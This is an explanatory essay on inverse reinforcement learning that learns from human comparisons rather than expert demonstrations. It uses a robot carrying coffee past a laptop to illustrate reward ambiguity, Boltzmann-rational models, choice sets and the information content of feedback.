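# Learning what a person wants from non-expert behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning with preference feedback instead of expert demonstrations

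## Rewards, demonstrations and preferences: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function scores states and actions, and so defines what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a learning program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented early methods for IRL, intended for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

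Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because rewards are hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving as an example. A designer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It is easier to record good drivers and infer the weights from their behaviour.

Classical IRL assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal or close to it. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that this is rarely true in robotics, because remote controls are awkward, robot arms have many joints, and people can only attend to so much at once. But people who can't demonstrate a task well can often tell which of two attempts went better. A teacher who works this way provides mediocre attempts and preferences between them, with few or no expert demonstrations.

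### The cup task

A robot stands at a kitchen counter holding a full cup of coffee. Its teacher wants the cup on the table and does not want it carried over the desk, where a laptop lies open. From the counter, the robot can move into the aisle or over the desk. From either spot, it can go to the table, the shelf or the sink, where it puts the cup down and the attempt ends. This toy task resembles a real one described in lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020), in which a robot had to hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics.

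The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, list its five parts:

- the states, here counter, aisle, desk, table, shelf and sink;
- the actions, here the moves between them;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state (in this kitchen every move succeeds);
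- a reward function, here 2 for reaching the table, −1 for passing over the desk and 0 for everything else;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later (here 1, so nothing shrinks).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted if the discount factor is below 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The kitchen allows six trajectories. The best goes through the aisle to the table and has a return of 2. Going over the desk to the table gives a return of 1, and going over the desk to the sink gives −1.

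The teacher carries this reward function around in some form but has never put numbers on it. The robot has to infer it.

### The inverse problem and its ambiguity

In the basic version of IRL the learner knows everything about the decision process except the reward, and sees an optimal policy or some trajectories from one. It must find a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. For a finite set of states Ng and Russell proved an exact condition, which The Gradient reproduces:

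(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a.

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and Pₐ holds those under the alternative. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the expert's policy continues from there. The condition therefore means that no single departure from the expert's choice leads, on average, to a better state. At the counter, the condition holds because the expert's move into the aisle leads to a state with value 2, while the move over the desk leads to a state with value 1.

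It also holds if every entry of R is zero. Then both sides are zero, no action is better than any other, and every policy is optimal, including the expert's and one that puts the cup in the sink every time. The all-zero reward is therefore always a correct but useless answer to the IRL problem as stated. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "degeneracy", but the more common name is reward ambiguity, which means that many reward functions explain the same data equally well.

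Excluding the zero reward does not remove the ambiguity. If the desk's reward were −10 instead of −1, the aisle route to the table would still be the best trajectory. A perfect demonstrator would behave exactly as before, so no number of perfect demonstrations in this kitchen could distinguish the two rewards. They can still lead to different behaviour when the furniture moves. If a chair blocks the way so that the aisle leads only to the shelf and the sink, a robot with a desk reward of −1 should carry the coffee over the laptop, for a return of 1 rather than the 0 it would get at the shelf. With a desk reward of −10, it should leave the cup on the shelf.

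Russell noted in 1998 that the problem was ill-posed in this way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the same fact that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Other kinds of feedback help, but Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback if all of it comes from one environment.

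An IRL method therefore needs a further principle to choose among the rewards that fit the data. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and they penalized large rewards so that only a few states have nonzero reward. Both heuristics are sensible, but neither follows from the data.

### A probability for every trajectory

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route, with room for demonstrators who make mistakes. They describe each trajectory by its features, such as how often it visits the table or crosses the desk, and ask for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations. Many distributions do. They take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference beyond what the matching requires.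 When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

P(τ) = exp(G(τ)) / Z,

where τ is a trajectory, G(τ) its return and Z the sum of exp(G) over all possible trajectories. Equal returns get equal probability, and each extra point of return multiplies the probability by about 2.72. In the cup task:

| Trajectory | Return | exp(return) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aisle, table | 2 | 7.389 | 0.575 |
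| desk, table | 1 | 2.718 | 0.212 |
| aisle, shelf | 0 | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| aisle, sink | 0 | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| desk, shelf | −1 | 0.368 | 0.029 |
| desk, sink | −1 | 0.368 | 0.029 |

The all-zero reward now gives each trajectory a probability of one sixth, so it no longer explains every demonstration as well as any other reward can. A demonstration of the aisle route to the table is about three and a half times as probable under the teacher's reward as under the all-zero reward.

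Fitting the model means adjusting the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each feature's reward changes in proportion to how often the feature occurs in the demonstrations minus how often it is expected to occur under the current model. Suppose the reward starts at zero and the teacher always shows the aisle route to the table. The table occurs in every demonstration but only a third of the time under the model, so its reward goes up in proportion to 2/3. The desk's reward goes down in proportion to 1/2, because the desk occurs half the time under the model and never in the demonstrations. The learned reward therefore depends on both the demonstrations and what the algorithm compares them with.

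Z is hard to compute because its number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the task. Here it has six terms and comes to 12.84, but with four actions per step and twenty steps it would have about 1.1 trillion terms. The learner also has to recompute Z every time it adjusts the reward, because Z depends on the reward.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every trajectory by working backwards from the end. In the cup task, the three final states contribute exp(2), 1 and 1, so the total for the aisle is 9.39. The desk has the same three continuations, each multiplied by exp(−1), so its total is 3.45. Adding the two gives 12.84 at the counter. The method could handle the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments, and learn route preferences from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers. The researchers still restricted the sum to a smaller class of reasonably good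 routes to save time. The recursion also requires the learner to know where every action leads.

### A probability for every comparison

Suppose the teacher demonstrates nothing, watches two attempts and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Larian and colleagues write as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β = 1 and the teacher compares the two ways of reaching the table, with returns of 2 and 1, the probability that she prefers the aisle is 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 0.73. At β = 3 it is 0.95, and at β = 0 it is 0.5. The denominator has only two terms, so computing it doesn't require a recursion.

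The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. Suppose both attempts end at the sink, one by way of the aisle and the other over the desk. The returns are then 0 and −1, and the probability is again 0.73, even though both attempts failed.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons and demonstrations as cases of the same formula, Boltzmann-rational choice, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its return. The two differ in the choice set, the alternatives the person is assumed to have had. For a comparison, this is the two trajectories on the screen, and for a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have produced. Removing four trajectories from the choice set doesn't change the odds between the remaining two. In the table above, one is 2.72 times as likely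 as the other both before the removal (0.575 and 0.212) and after it (0.73 and 0.27).

As β grows without limit, either kind of choice becomes a constraint that the chosen trajectory's return is at least as high as that of every other trajectory in the choice set. A demonstration then gives many inequalities and a comparison only one. But the learner can see the choice set of a comparison and has to guess that of a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Suppose the teacher believes that the aisle is blocked and carries the cup over the desk to the table. This trajectory has a probability of 0.79 among the three she thinks possible, but a learner who assumes all six are possible gives it 0.21 and may revise the reward until crossing the laptop looks harmless.

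The value of β raises a similar problem. Doubling every reward and halving β gives identical probabilities, so choices alone are not enough to distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing. β may also differ across the things a person does. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a robot that infers a poor reward because it wrongly assumes its user demonstrates rationally. If the robot learns a β for each type of feedback, it can ask for comparisons instead.

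Some work, including that of Larian and colleagues, uses the same name for a variant that applies the Boltzmann rule to each action in a demonstration instead of to the whole trajectory. The two versions agree in the cup task only because the aisle and the desk offer the same continuations. They differ in an example from Ziebart and colleagues, which has three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. The trajectory model gives each path a probability of one third, while the action model gives one half to the path that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the other two.

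### Teaching as a loop

In interactive teaching, the data arrive while the agent is still learning. The agent acts, the person reacts, and the agent updates its reward or policy before acting again. Zhang and colleagues describe two common forms. A trainer may rate the agent's decisions as they happen, or may watch two behaviours and choose between them. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a system that used the second form. The survey compares the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback.

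Such a loop produces a teaching record. The record contains the agent's trajectories, usually in the order in which they happened, and the person's signals about them: comparisons, ratings, stops and corrections. It also includes any stretches where the person took over the controls. A short record from the kitchen might cover a session of two rounds. In round one, the robot goes over the desk to the sink, then through the aisle to the sink, and the teacher prefers the second attempt. In round two, it goes through the aisle to the shelf, then over the desk to the table, and she again prefers the second attempt.

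None of the four trajectories is the one she wants. An IRL algorithm that takes them as its expert set, the data it treats as examples of wanted behaviour, would find two visits to the sink and one to the table. Beyond the robot's own clumsy attempts, only the two comparisons in this record give information about her wishes, and a standard IRL algorithm cannot take them as input.

### Model-free methods, and who counts as an expert

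Ng and Russell's condition, through the matrices P₁ and Pₐ, and the backward recursion for Z both require knowledge of where actions lead, which a robot in a real kitchen seldom has. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) divide IRL methods into model-based and model-free ones. A model-free method works from sampled experience, with no known or learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Instead of calculating a policy's value from a model, it runs the policy many times and averages the returns, which is the Monte Carlo approach that lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give for the case without a model. It can also estimate Z from samples, or train a classifier to distinguish the expert trajectories from the agent's own, as adversarial IRL does.

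A model-free method does not need a model of the environment, but it still relies on a model of the person, usually a Boltzmann one. If that model is wrong, no amount of sampling from the environment will reveal the error.

Whether a trajectory is "expert" depends on the task. Carrying the cup through the aisle to the sink is a failure if the teacher wants coffee at the table, but a flawless demonstration if the teacher wants the cup washed and the laptop dry. Under the all-zero reward, all six trajectories are expert demonstrations, which is another way of describing reward ambiguity. A learner that does not yet know the task cannot pick out the expert trajectories by looking at them, so someone has to vouch for them or some other signal has to identify them.

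Nobody vouched for the behaviour in the kitchen record, which raises two questions. The first is when trajectories that no expert produced carry information about the wanted task, and whether that information comes from the trajectories themselves or from the human judgements stored with them. The second is whether a model-free IRL algorithm can use that information without any real expert demonstrations.

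## What it means for a trajectory to carry information about the task

A trajectory carries information about the task if it would probably have looked different had the teacher wanted something else. Information theory provides a way to measure how much. Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely rewards. The table reward gives 2 points for the cup being on the table, and the sink reward gives 2 points for it being in the sink. Both subtract a point for crossing the desk and give 0 for everything else.

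The learner's uncertainty about the reward R is the entropy H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r), where p(r) is the probability of candidate r. Two equally likely candidates make 1 bit, and certainty makes 0. The mutual information between the reward and some data D is the amount of uncertainty that the data remove on average:

I(R; D) = H(R) − H(R | D) = E[log₂(p(D | R) / p(D))].

H(R | D) is the learner's remaining entropy about R after seeing the data, averaged over the possible data. p(D | R) is the probability of the data if R is the true reward, and p(D) is that probability averaged over the candidate rewards. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) uses the mutual information between R and D, usually called expected information gain in that setting, to choose survey questions or experimental settings.

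A robot that picks every move at random takes each of the six routes through the kitchen with probability 1/6, whatever the teacher wants. This means p(D | R) equals p(D), so the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and the random walk carries no information, however many times the robot repeats it. About a sixth of the walks would go through the aisle to the table, which is perfect behaviour under the table reward, but they would give the learner no evidence for that reward.

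A comparison is more informative. Suppose the robot goes through the aisle twice, once to the table and once to the sink, and the teacher has a 0.9 probability of picking the attempt that her true reward favours. (In the Bradley–Terry model this means a β of about 1.1, since the returns differ by 2.) After her answer, the learner gives one candidate a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the comparison supplies 0.53 bits. Asking the same question again would add only 0.21 bits, because the learner is already fairly sure. No comparison with two possible answers can supply more than 1 bit, which Bıyık calls an important limitation of comparative feedback.

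### From the teacher's signals to the robot's behaviour

Neither attempt in that comparison had to come from an expert, and all the information came from the teacher's answer. But the robot learns from her answers, so one might expect its own later attempts to carry information too. The argument runs as follows:

1. The teacher's signals depend on the task she wants.
2. The robot's later behaviour depends on those signals.
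3. So the recorded trajectories depend on the task she wants.

The teacher's signals depend on the task unless she answers at random or only sees attempts that both rewards rank the same way. The robot's behaviour depends on her signals if it learns at all. For an ordinary robot, which moves towards whatever the teacher prefers, behaviour therefore depends on the task too. This doesn't follow for every robot, because dependence does not always pass along a chain. Suppose a signal consists of the teacher's choice and the time she takes to make it, and the robot reacts only to the time. Its behaviour then depends on her signals but may have nothing to do with what she wants.

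The robot's behaviour also carries a measurable amount of information. Suppose its next attempt ends at the place the teacher's answer favoured with probability 0.8, and at the other place with probability 0.2. The cup ends up where the teacher really wants it if her answer is right and the robot follows it (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if her answer is wrong and the robot goes against it (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so the total probability is 0.74. An onlooker who sees this attempt but did not hear the answer therefore gets 0.17 bits about what she wants. Ten attempts after the same answer, each following it independently with probability 0.8, would give 0.50 bits. More attempts would bring the total closer to the 0.53 bits in the answer itself but never above it, because they only help the onlooker work out what the teacher answered.

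Someone who heard the teacher choose the table already gives the table reward a probability of 0.9. The robot's next attempt goes to the table with probability 0.8 whether the table reward or the sink reward is true, because the robot acts on her choice and has no other information about what she wants. The attempt therefore leaves the 0.9 unchanged. It gives 0.17 bits of information about the reward to the onlooker, who did not hear the choice, and none to anyone who did.

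### What trajectories add to a complete record

The same holds for a whole teaching record. Let τₜ be the trajectory or pair of trajectories in round t, sₜ the teacher's signal about it and hₜ₋₁ everything before that round. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into contributions, each measured given what came earlier:

I(R; record) = Σₜ I(R; τₜ | hₜ₋₁) + Σₜ I(R; sₜ | τₜ, hₜ₋₁).

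Suppose the person never takes the controls and the robot's starting policy is independent of R. Suppose also that the record contains every signal the robot received, and that the kitchen itself gives no clue to R. The robot then produces τₜ from the policy it computed from hₜ₋₁, from chance and from the way the kitchen responds to its moves. Given hₜ₋₁, none of these varies with R. Every term I(R; τₜ | hₜ₋₁) is therefore zero, which leaves

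I(R; record) = Σₜ I(R; sₜ | τₜ, hₜ₋₁).

The trajectories determine how informative each signal can be, but add nothing beyond the signals.

This is a short derivation from the chain rule, not a published theorem about teaching, but experimental design has closely related results. The trajectory corresponds to the experiment a researcher runs, and the teacher's signal corresponds to the outcome. Foster and colleagues proved that the total expected information from a sequence of adaptive experiments is the sum of the conditional gains from each. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) shows that this sum is a true mutual information when a policy picks the experiments at random, as an exploring robot does. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) covers outcomes that depend on the whole history, which matters if a teacher grows stricter during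 the session.

The probabilities of choosing each experiment cancel out of such calculations only if the policy affects the outcomes solely through the experiments it selects. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (Phillips and Kerrigan, 2026) states this condition. A teacher breaks it if her answers also reflect practice runs that nobody recorded.

By the formula, her answer in round one of the kitchen record supplies 0 bits about whether the table reward or the sink reward is true, because both attempts ended at the sink and both rewards score the aisle route one point higher. In round two, with β = 1.1, she prefers the desk route to the table over the aisle route to the shelf with probability 0.75 under the table reward and 0.25 under the sink reward, so her answer supplies 0.19 bits. Round one would still supply about 0.05 bits about whether crossing the desk loses a point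 or nothing.

A robot can therefore learn faster by choosing what to show. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum describe a robot that draws several reward functions from its current belief, works out the best behaviour for each, and takes candidate trajectories from that behaviour. For each candidate, the robot predicts which moves a person would mark as good or bad and how far each mark would shift its belief. It then shows the person the candidate with the largest expected total shift. They illustrate the idea, but don't test it, with queries about single actions in one small grid world. The robot started with two demonstrations and a policy loss of 60%, and the loss reached 0% after four iterations.

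### When trajectories do add something

Real records often break the assumptions behind the formula. The signals may be missing, for instance because a company kept the robot's logs but discarded the teacher's clicks. Anyone working from those logs is in the onlooker's position. The trajectories retain some of the information from the lost signals, and at most all of it. Methods that infer a reward from a learner's progress depend on this retained information.

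Trajectories also show how the environment responds to actions. A robot that knows the cup belongs on the table still has to learn that the aisle leads there, and random walks are a good way to learn this. This knowledge is about the kitchen, not the teacher's wishes, so by itself it adds nothing to I(R; record), but it can make a signal more informative. If the teacher says "good" as the robot steps into the aisle, the learner can connect her remark with the table only if it knows where the aisle leads. The formula already includes this gain, because it measures each signal given the trajectories.

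The environment can also contain clues to the reward, because people arrange their homes to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues discuss a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If people live there and the carpet is still pristine, they have presumably avoided walking on it, and the robot should probably do the same. A trajectory that records the state of the carpet carries this information even if the robot wandered past it at random.

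A pretrained policy carries information from human data collected before the session. If the robot's first attempt has a 0.7 probability of ending where this teacher wants the cup, that attempt supplies 0.12 bits before she gives any feedback. Whether this information is new to the learner depends on its prior. If the pretraining data only show that most people want their coffee on the table, and the prior already reflects that, the first attempt adds nothing.

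Finally, the teacher may take the controls for part of an attempt. Her wishes then affect the trajectory directly, so it can carry information that no separate signal contains, even if she drives badly. A perfect demonstrator avoids crossing the desk whether the penalty is 1 point or 10, so her behaviour supplies 0 bits about which it is. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 crosses the desk 27% of the time if the penalty is 1 point and almost never if it is 10. If the learner considers the two penalties equally likely, each of her attempts supplies about 0.15 bits.

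*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some families of decision problems, perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely. The proof assumes that the learner sees the person's whole policy, including the exact probability of every action, so a few trajectories would give less information.

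They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards and therefore 2 bits to learn. A driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way under every reward, so her trajectories supplied less than 0.01 bits. A short-sighted driver drove worse, but her trajectories supplied about 1 bit because she would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

### Carrying information and decoding it

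Chan and colleagues point out that mutual information is an upper limit on how much any inference procedure can improve on the prior. To reach that limit, the learner needs p(D | R), a model of how the source of the data behaves under each reward. The onlooker in the kitchen gets 0.17 bits only by knowing how reliable the teacher is and how often the robot follows her answers.

The same data can make a learner's estimate of the reward worse if its model of the teacher is wrong. Suppose a learner reads the teacher's labels backwards, taking the attempt she prefers for the worse one. The comparison still carries 0.53 bits, but nine times out of ten this learner gives the true reward a probability of only 0.1. Log loss, a standard measure of such errors, is −log₂ of the probability that the learner gives to the truth. It averages 0.47 bits for a learner that reads the labels correctly, 1 bit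 for one that ignores them and 3.0 bits for one that reads them backwards.

Chan and colleagues found the same danger in simulations of people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism. A learner that treated these people as merely noisy could do worse than if it had kept its prior. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer.

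### Reward-rational choice

Reward-rational choice, the framework Jeon and colleagues use for comparisons and demonstrations, also supplies a source model for many other human signals. The modeller must specify both the choice set and a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. This mapping is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. The Boltzmann formula then uses the return of the trajectory each option stands for.

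| Signal | Choice set | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two attempts on the screen | the attempts themselves |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could produce | the trajectories themselves |
| Rating | "good" or "bad" | "good": the robot's attempt; "bad": the attempt the person expected |
| Switching off | switch the robot off or leave it running | off: the robot stops where it is; running: it carries on |
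| Instruction | the sentences the person might say | trajectories that fit each sentence |

Ratings show why the grounding function matters. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. Suppose the table reward is true, β is 1 and the robot carries the cup over the desk to the table, for a return of 1. A teacher who expected the aisle route, with its return of 2, rates the attempt "bad" with probability 0.73. If she had expected the robot to cross the desk to the sink, for a return of −1, she would rate the same attempt "good" with probability 0.88. A learner that treated her ratings as rewards would wrongly infer that her goal had changed.

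The framework also covers information that people reveal without trying to teach. Someone who switches a robot off in a panic is only trying to prevent an accident, but the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a very low reward. The type of signal may also be informative, since a person who uses the off switch has chosen it over a gentler correction. If the signals are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities to combine comparisons, ratings and instructions from one record.

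Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. The Boltzmann distribution is the highest-entropy distribution that fits this description, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Changing β allows for larger or smaller errors, but two options with equal returns must always be equally likely. The formula therefore does not fit a teacher who never noticed one of them, unless the modeller removes that option from the choice set.

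### The user who spills the coffee

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm is hard to control, and even her best demonstration spills 75% of the coffee. The robot assigns equal probability to two rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling.

Some numbers make the problem concrete. Let the upright reward subtract a point for each quarter of the coffee that she spills, let the spilling reward add a point, and let β be 1. In reality, she can spill either three quarters of the coffee or all of it. What the robot learns from her demonstration depends on the choice set it assumes:

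| Assumed choice set (share spilled) | Probability of her demonstration under the upright reward | Probability under the spilling reward | Learned probability of the upright reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 75 or 100% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 75% only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The trajectory is the same in every row. If the robot assumes she could have done anything, it concludes that she probably likes spilling, since most of the alternatives spill less. If it knows what she was able to do, it concludes that she avoided the only worse option. Given the options she actually had, one such demonstration carries 0.16 bits of information about the reward, but a robot that assumes she could have done anything will confidently draw the wrong conclusion from it.

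Jonnavittula and Losey argue that robots should err towards assuming too small a choice set. They prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too large a set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too small a set will at worst learn nothing. Waiting for the person to reveal her choice set is slow, because she avoids her worst options when trying to teach the task. In their example with two options and β = 5, the chance that she has shown the worse one after 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

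One method builds a choice set from the demonstrations by adding trajectories that the person might have produced with noisier, sparser or steadier joystick inputs. In a study with ten university students and three tasks, it estimated the reward more accurately than a method that assumed the students could demonstrate anything. The sample was small, and the experimenters deliberately made the robot arm hard to control.

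Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest erring in the opposite direction, by assuming a choice set that is too large. They simulated people choosing from random sets of routes through grids with lava, and measured how much return a robot lost by assuming the wrong set. The average loss was largest, at 2.06, when the robot's set included a better route than any the person had and also left out some of the person's routes. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the robot's set, in which case the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. A larger set makes this less likely because it usually contains a route worse than the one the person chose.

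The conflict is smaller than it looks. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, assuming too large a set of alternatives helped slightly when the person could take the best route (an average loss of −0.04) but did harm when she could not (0.23). Assuming too small a set led to an average loss of 0.04. These averages are weak evidence because they come from only 24 cases each and the results varied widely, but they agree with the proofs of Jonnavittula and Losey. The person who spills her coffee cannot produce the best trajectory, and neither can others who demonstrate poorly because the controls are too hard. With such people, it is safer for the robot to assume too few alternatives than too many.

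## Demonstrations and preference feedback compared

The size of the choice set also limits how much a person can convey with one choice, since a choice among K options supplies at most log₂ K bits. A comparison between two options supplies at most 1 bit, or 1.58 bits if the person can also answer "about equal". In a task with twenty steps and four actions per step, a demonstration is one of 4²⁰ trajectories, so it can supply up to 40 bits, as much as forty perfectly informative two-option comparisons.

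### Bits from one demonstration and one comparison

Real demonstrations fall short of this limit because people make mistakes. Suppose the robot knows only that the teacher wants the cup in one of three places (table, shelf or sink), with 2 points for the right place, and that she wants the robot to avoid either the desk or the aisle, with a 1-point penalty if it doesn't. That makes six equally likely rewards, or 2.58 bits of uncertainty, and each reward has a different best trajectory. The table gives the information in one Boltzmann-rational demonstration and in the most informative comparison, which is between two attempts that differ in both route and destination.

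| β | One demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 3 | 2.26 bits | 0.82 bits |
| no errors | 2.58 bits | 1 bit |

At equal β, the demonstration supplies two to three times as much information as the comparison. But a teacher's β may be higher for comparisons, since judging an attempt is often easier than steering a robot arm. A teacher who compares with β = 3 and demonstrates with β = 1 conveys slightly more information with a comparison (0.82 bits) than with a demonstration (0.78 bits).

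The learner also has to know how skilled the teacher is. If it ignores her demonstration, its log loss is 2.58 bits. If it correctly assumes β = 1, the loss falls to 1.80. If it assumes β = 3 when the truth is 1, the loss rises to 3.09, which is worse than ignoring her. With the best comparison, the same mistake gives a loss of only 2.61. A comparison is less informative than a demonstration, but in this example overrating the teacher also does less harm when the learner uses a comparison.

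Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations with preference feedback in a small environment, assuming error-free feedback and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights, because each one implies that many alternatives are worse. But with unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

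### What unlimited data leave open

The kitchen example shows why the order changes. A perfect demonstrator takes the aisle to the table whether the penalty for crossing the desk is 1 point or 10. But the penalty does affect her preference between two trajectories she would never demonstrate, the desk route to the table and the aisle route to the shelf. She prefers the desk route if the penalty is 1 point (1 against 0) and the aisle route if it is 10 (−8 against 0).

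*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general way to compare how ambiguous data sources are. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns the data a learner would see with unlimited data collection. A source distinguishes two rewards if the function returns different data for them. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if f distinguishes every pair of rewards that g distinguishes. This always holds when g's data can be calculated from f's.

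In the kitchen, a complete ranking of the six trajectories determines which one is best, and therefore what a perfect demonstrator would do. So error-free comparisons are no more ambiguous than perfect demonstrations, and the example of the two desk penalties shows that they are strictly less ambiguous.

Error-free comparisons still cannot distinguish a desk penalty of 0.5 points from one of 1.5, because any penalty between 0 and 2 gives the same ranking. This doesn't matter as long as every move succeeds, since the aisle route to the table is best under both penalties. It does matter if the floor is slippery and half the attempts to go from the aisle to the table end at the shelf. The aisle route is then worth 1 point on average, while the desk route is worth 1.5 points under the smaller penalty and 0.5 under the larger, so the robot should take the desk route under the smaller penalty and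 the aisle route under the larger.

One remedy is to ask about average behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines a policy comparison, in which a person says which of two sets of trajectories she prefers. The sets usually come from two other agents, neither of which has to share her goals. If one set contains slippery trips through the aisle and the other contains trips over the desk, her preference shows whether the penalty is above or below 1 point.

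Errors in comparisons are informative, as they are in demonstrations, provided they follow the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, a teacher prefers the aisle route to the table over the desk route 62% of the time if the penalty is 0.5, and 82% of the time if it is 1.5, so the error rate indicates the size of the penalty. Suppose that β is known, every move succeeds, and demonstrations follow the trajectory model. Then unlimited demonstrations and unlimited comparisons of complete attempts from the counter reveal the same information, which is only the differences in return between those attempts. The advantage of comparisons with unlimited data comes from assuming that nobody makes mistakes.

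Some changes to the reward cannot be detected from complete attempts. If the robot gets 3 extra points for entering the aisle and loses 3 for leaving it, every complete attempt has the same return as before, so neither demonstrations nor comparisons of such attempts can reveal the change. This is an example of potential shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so the ambiguity does not matter when the goal is only to find the best policy.

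Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the teacher's original reward from the shaped one. Under the original reward, a clip of the robot entering the aisle and a clip of it going from the aisle to the shelf both score 0. Under the shaped reward they score 3 and −3, so a Boltzmann-rational teacher would almost always prefer the first. This assumes that the teacher adds up the reward within each clip and ignores where the robot is heading, which real people may not do.

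### Recognising good behaviour without performing it

Comparisons also help people who can demonstrate a task well, because even skilled demonstrators may act differently from how they want a robot to act. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drive.

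Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system for tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. It runs three processes at once:

1. An agent learns, by reinforcement learning, to collect as much reward as possible from a neural network that predicts rewards.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from the agent's attempts, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. She can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
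3. The network adjusts its predictions to fit her answers under the Bradley–Terry model, with an allowance for a 10% chance that she answers at random.

This loop uses no expert trajectories. The researchers also made every attempt the same length, because ending an attempt when the robot falls over, as many simulations do, reveals part of the task.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested a system that learns from comparisons of short video clips on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Most of the human feedback came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. On the robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Human answers were between 50% and 100% as efficient as simulated error-free answers, although each human result came from a single run. The Atari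 games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned most of them to some degree but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. Backflips would be hard to demonstrate with a joystick or to specify in a reward function.

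Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and the original tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback. About 5,000 answers would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

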